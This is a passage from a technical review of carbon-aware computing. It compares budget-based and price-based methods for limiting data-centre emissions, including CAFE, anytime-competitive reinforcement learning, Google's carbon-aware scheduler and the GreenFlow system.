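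Each choice therefore affects how much reprocessing later ones require, which makes routing a problem with states, like those in the reinforcement learning sections. CarbonRouter, the program that Zhang and colleagues propose, accounts for reprocessing when it evaluates each option and predicts whether a switch is likely to be reversed at the next turn. In simulations, it emitted 16 per cent less than a recent carbon-aware router that ignores reprocessing. However, it minimises emissions subject to constraints on quality and speed, so it has no carbon budget and no price to learn.

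### Spending only what has been saved

An application can also keep to a carbon budget without a learned price. In simulations by Lierse and colleagues, an application had a weekly allowance of 10.08 kg of CO₂, which became available at a constant rate. The application saved what it did not need and used it when demand rose, but it could not use any of the allowance early. When it ran out, it had to pause. The alternative was a fixed limit on the emission rate, under which any unused allowance was lost.

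The table shows four of the six weeks they simulated.

| Week in 2024 | Tasks finished, fixed rate | Tasks finished, budget | Tasks finished, no limit | Emissions with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, January | 236,000 | 322,000 | 490,000 | 9.52 kg |
| Germany, April | 196,000 | 228,000 | 490,000 | 9.59 kg |
| Poland, early January | 27,000 | 27,000 | 490,000 | 10.05 kg |
| France, June | 490,000 | 490,000 | 490,000 | 0.37 kg |

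The 36 per cent gain reported earlier comes from the January week in Germany, and the gain in April was 16 per cent. The carbon limit never mattered in France because the grid was so clean. In Poland, the grid was so dirty that the application had nothing to save.

In the Polish case, a tight budget cut emissions by 75 per cent compared with no limit, but it cut finished tasks by 94 per cent. A server in the simulation draws 50 watts even when idle, nearly half of its total power at 10 per cent utilisation, so slowing it down reduces emissions proportionally much less than it reduces work.

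Emissions stayed within the budget in all six weeks. The budget is a hard limit, and GAR-PD offers nothing comparable. But the simulated application had exact readings and could react to them immediately. With delayed readings, it would need a reserve.

### A queue that acts as a price

*CAFE* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a program for training one AI model across many data centres, also works without reinforcement learning. The data centres may not share raw data across borders, so each one trains on its own data and sends only its updates to the model. Every hour, CAFE picks which data centres take part, favouring those on clean grids and those whose updates best represent the whole group.

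CAFE keeps a running total q of past overspending, which researchers in this field call a virtual queue:

q ← max(0, q + c − b)

Here c is the hour's emissions and b is an equal share of the total budget. CAFE then chooses the group of data centres that maximises V × U − q × c, where U measures how useful the group is for training and V is a constant. Dividing by V gives U − (q/V) × c, so q/V is the multiplier on emissions. Each extra tonne raises this multiplier by 1/V, so 1/V is the step size η. A large V favours training over the budget, just as a small step size does in the earlier methods.

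Multiplied by the number of hours T, the bound that Bian and colleagues proved becomes

total overspend ≤ √(q₀² + MT) − q₀

where q₀ is the starting value of the queue and M is a constant that grows with V. If the queue starts at zero, this is a square-root bound on weak violation. A higher starting value makes carbon expensive from the first hour and so reduces the early overspending. If M were 1, for example, raising q₀ from 0 to 10 would lower the bound after 200 hours from 14 tonnes to 7. The drawback is that fewer data centres take part at first, which can reduce accuracy.

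Bian and colleagues simulated 30 data centres with real carbon intensities and a budget of 400 tonnes over 200 hours. They used a small image classifier in place of a large model. CAFE stayed within the budget on average over three runs and had the best accuracy of the methods they compared. With a larger V, accuracy rose and emissions moved further from the budget, as the theorem suggests.

The closest competitor used no price and instead spread any unused allowance evenly over the remaining hours. It reached similar final accuracy but learned more slowly because it used fewer data centres early on. This simpler rule might be good enough for a training run in which only the final model matters.

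### Staying close to a trusted policy at every step

Neither GAR-PD nor CAFE guarantees that emissions stay below a limit at every moment. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, give a guarantee of this kind, but the limit depends on a policy that the operator already trusts. After every step h of every episode, the agent's total cost must satisfy

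cost so far ≤ (1 + s) × (trusted policy's cost so far) + h × u

The operator chooses the slack s and the extra allowance u. (The paper writes λ for s, but it is not a price.)

The agent can't observe what the trusted policy would have spent, because it is not running that policy. It must therefore be given in advance how strongly a change of action can affect costs and later states, and how quickly these effects fade under the trusted policy. It uses these figures to calculate how far its next action may safely differ from the trusted one. If the learned policy's action is outside this range, the agent takes the nearest action inside it. Staying close to the trusted policy now allows the agent to differ more from it later.

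The guarantee holds for any learned policy, even a random one, so it covers the earliest episodes of training too. But the best policy may lie outside the permitted range, in which case the agent keeps losing some reward no matter how long it learns.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on scheduling work in a data centre, using five months of 2019 data on Californian renewable generation and demand for cloud computing. The reward combined revenue with a penalty for carbon, and the cost being limited was the backlog of unfinished work. Their method never exceeded the limit. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning kept the average cost within its limit but exceeded the step-by-step limit in 27.5 per cent of cases with s = 2 and 58.6 per cent with s = 6. The slack was generous, since s = 2 allows three times the trusted policy's cost, plus the extra allowance.

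A second experiment, closer to GAR-PD, involves choosing how large an AI model to run in a small data centre with a battery and renewable power. Here the step-by-step limit applies to carbon, measured as the square of the fossil energy used when those sources fall short, so large shortfalls count disproportionately. The new method lost more reward than ordinary constrained learning with the same slack. Yang and colleagues do not report how often ordinary learning broke the limit in this experiment.

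### Systems in operation

Google uses forecasts instead of a learned price to limit computing in its data centres when the grid's electricity is carbon-intensive. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. Each day, it forecasts the next day's carbon intensity and computing demand, then sets hourly limits for work that can wait up to 24 hours, such as video processing. Search, Maps and the machines that cloud customers rent are exempt.

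The program that sets these limits minimises a weighted sum of carbon emissions and peak power. Google chooses the weight on carbon, which is a fixed cost per kilogram and so does not rise when emissions are high. The program also has no carbon budget.

The system does have a target for its effect on users. In each group of machines, the limits may leave too little capacity for the day's flexible work on at most about 3 per cent of days. To meet this target, it plans for the 97th percentile of demand, based on its forecasting errors over the previous 90 days. If demand comes close to the planned capacity on two days in a row, the system stops limiting that group for a week. Planning for such high demand reduces the benefit. In one group with less predictable demand, average capacity was 33 per cent above actual demand, and the power reduction lasted three hours, compared with six in a more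 predictable group.

For two months in 2021, Google decided at random each day which groups of machines to limit. The limited groups used 1 to 2 per cent less power during the hours when carbon intensity was highest. When Google gave carbon more weight and allowed deeper cuts, these groups completed slightly less flexible work per day, although the system is supposed to delay work without reducing it. Some jobs apparently moved to other locations. Radovanović and colleagues do not report how often the 3 per cent target was missed and leave the effect on total emissions to later research.

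Companies also use prices and budgets to allocate computing. *DCAF* (2020) describes an advertising system at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that treats computing capacity as a knapsack budget and gives more of it to more valuable requests. The system achieved the same business results with 20 per cent less computation. *GreenFlow* (2023) describes a recommendation system at the Chinese payments company Ant Group that puts a price on computation and recalculates it every few seconds or minutes. The system reduced computation by 41 per cent, saving about 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 3 tonnes of carbon a day.

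GreenFlow is the best evidence that this kind of Lagrange multiplier can work in a large commercial service. But its budget limits computation, so dirtier electricity would raise emissions without raising the multiplier.

No one appears to have published a comparison of a deployed system's overspending with a proven bound. The operator of a router like GAR-PD could start with its own logs, which record the emissions of every request. Checking the ledger rule would reveal little, because it holds automatically for the recorded emissions. Publishing how high the price rose and how often the rolling average exceeded the budget would be more useful.
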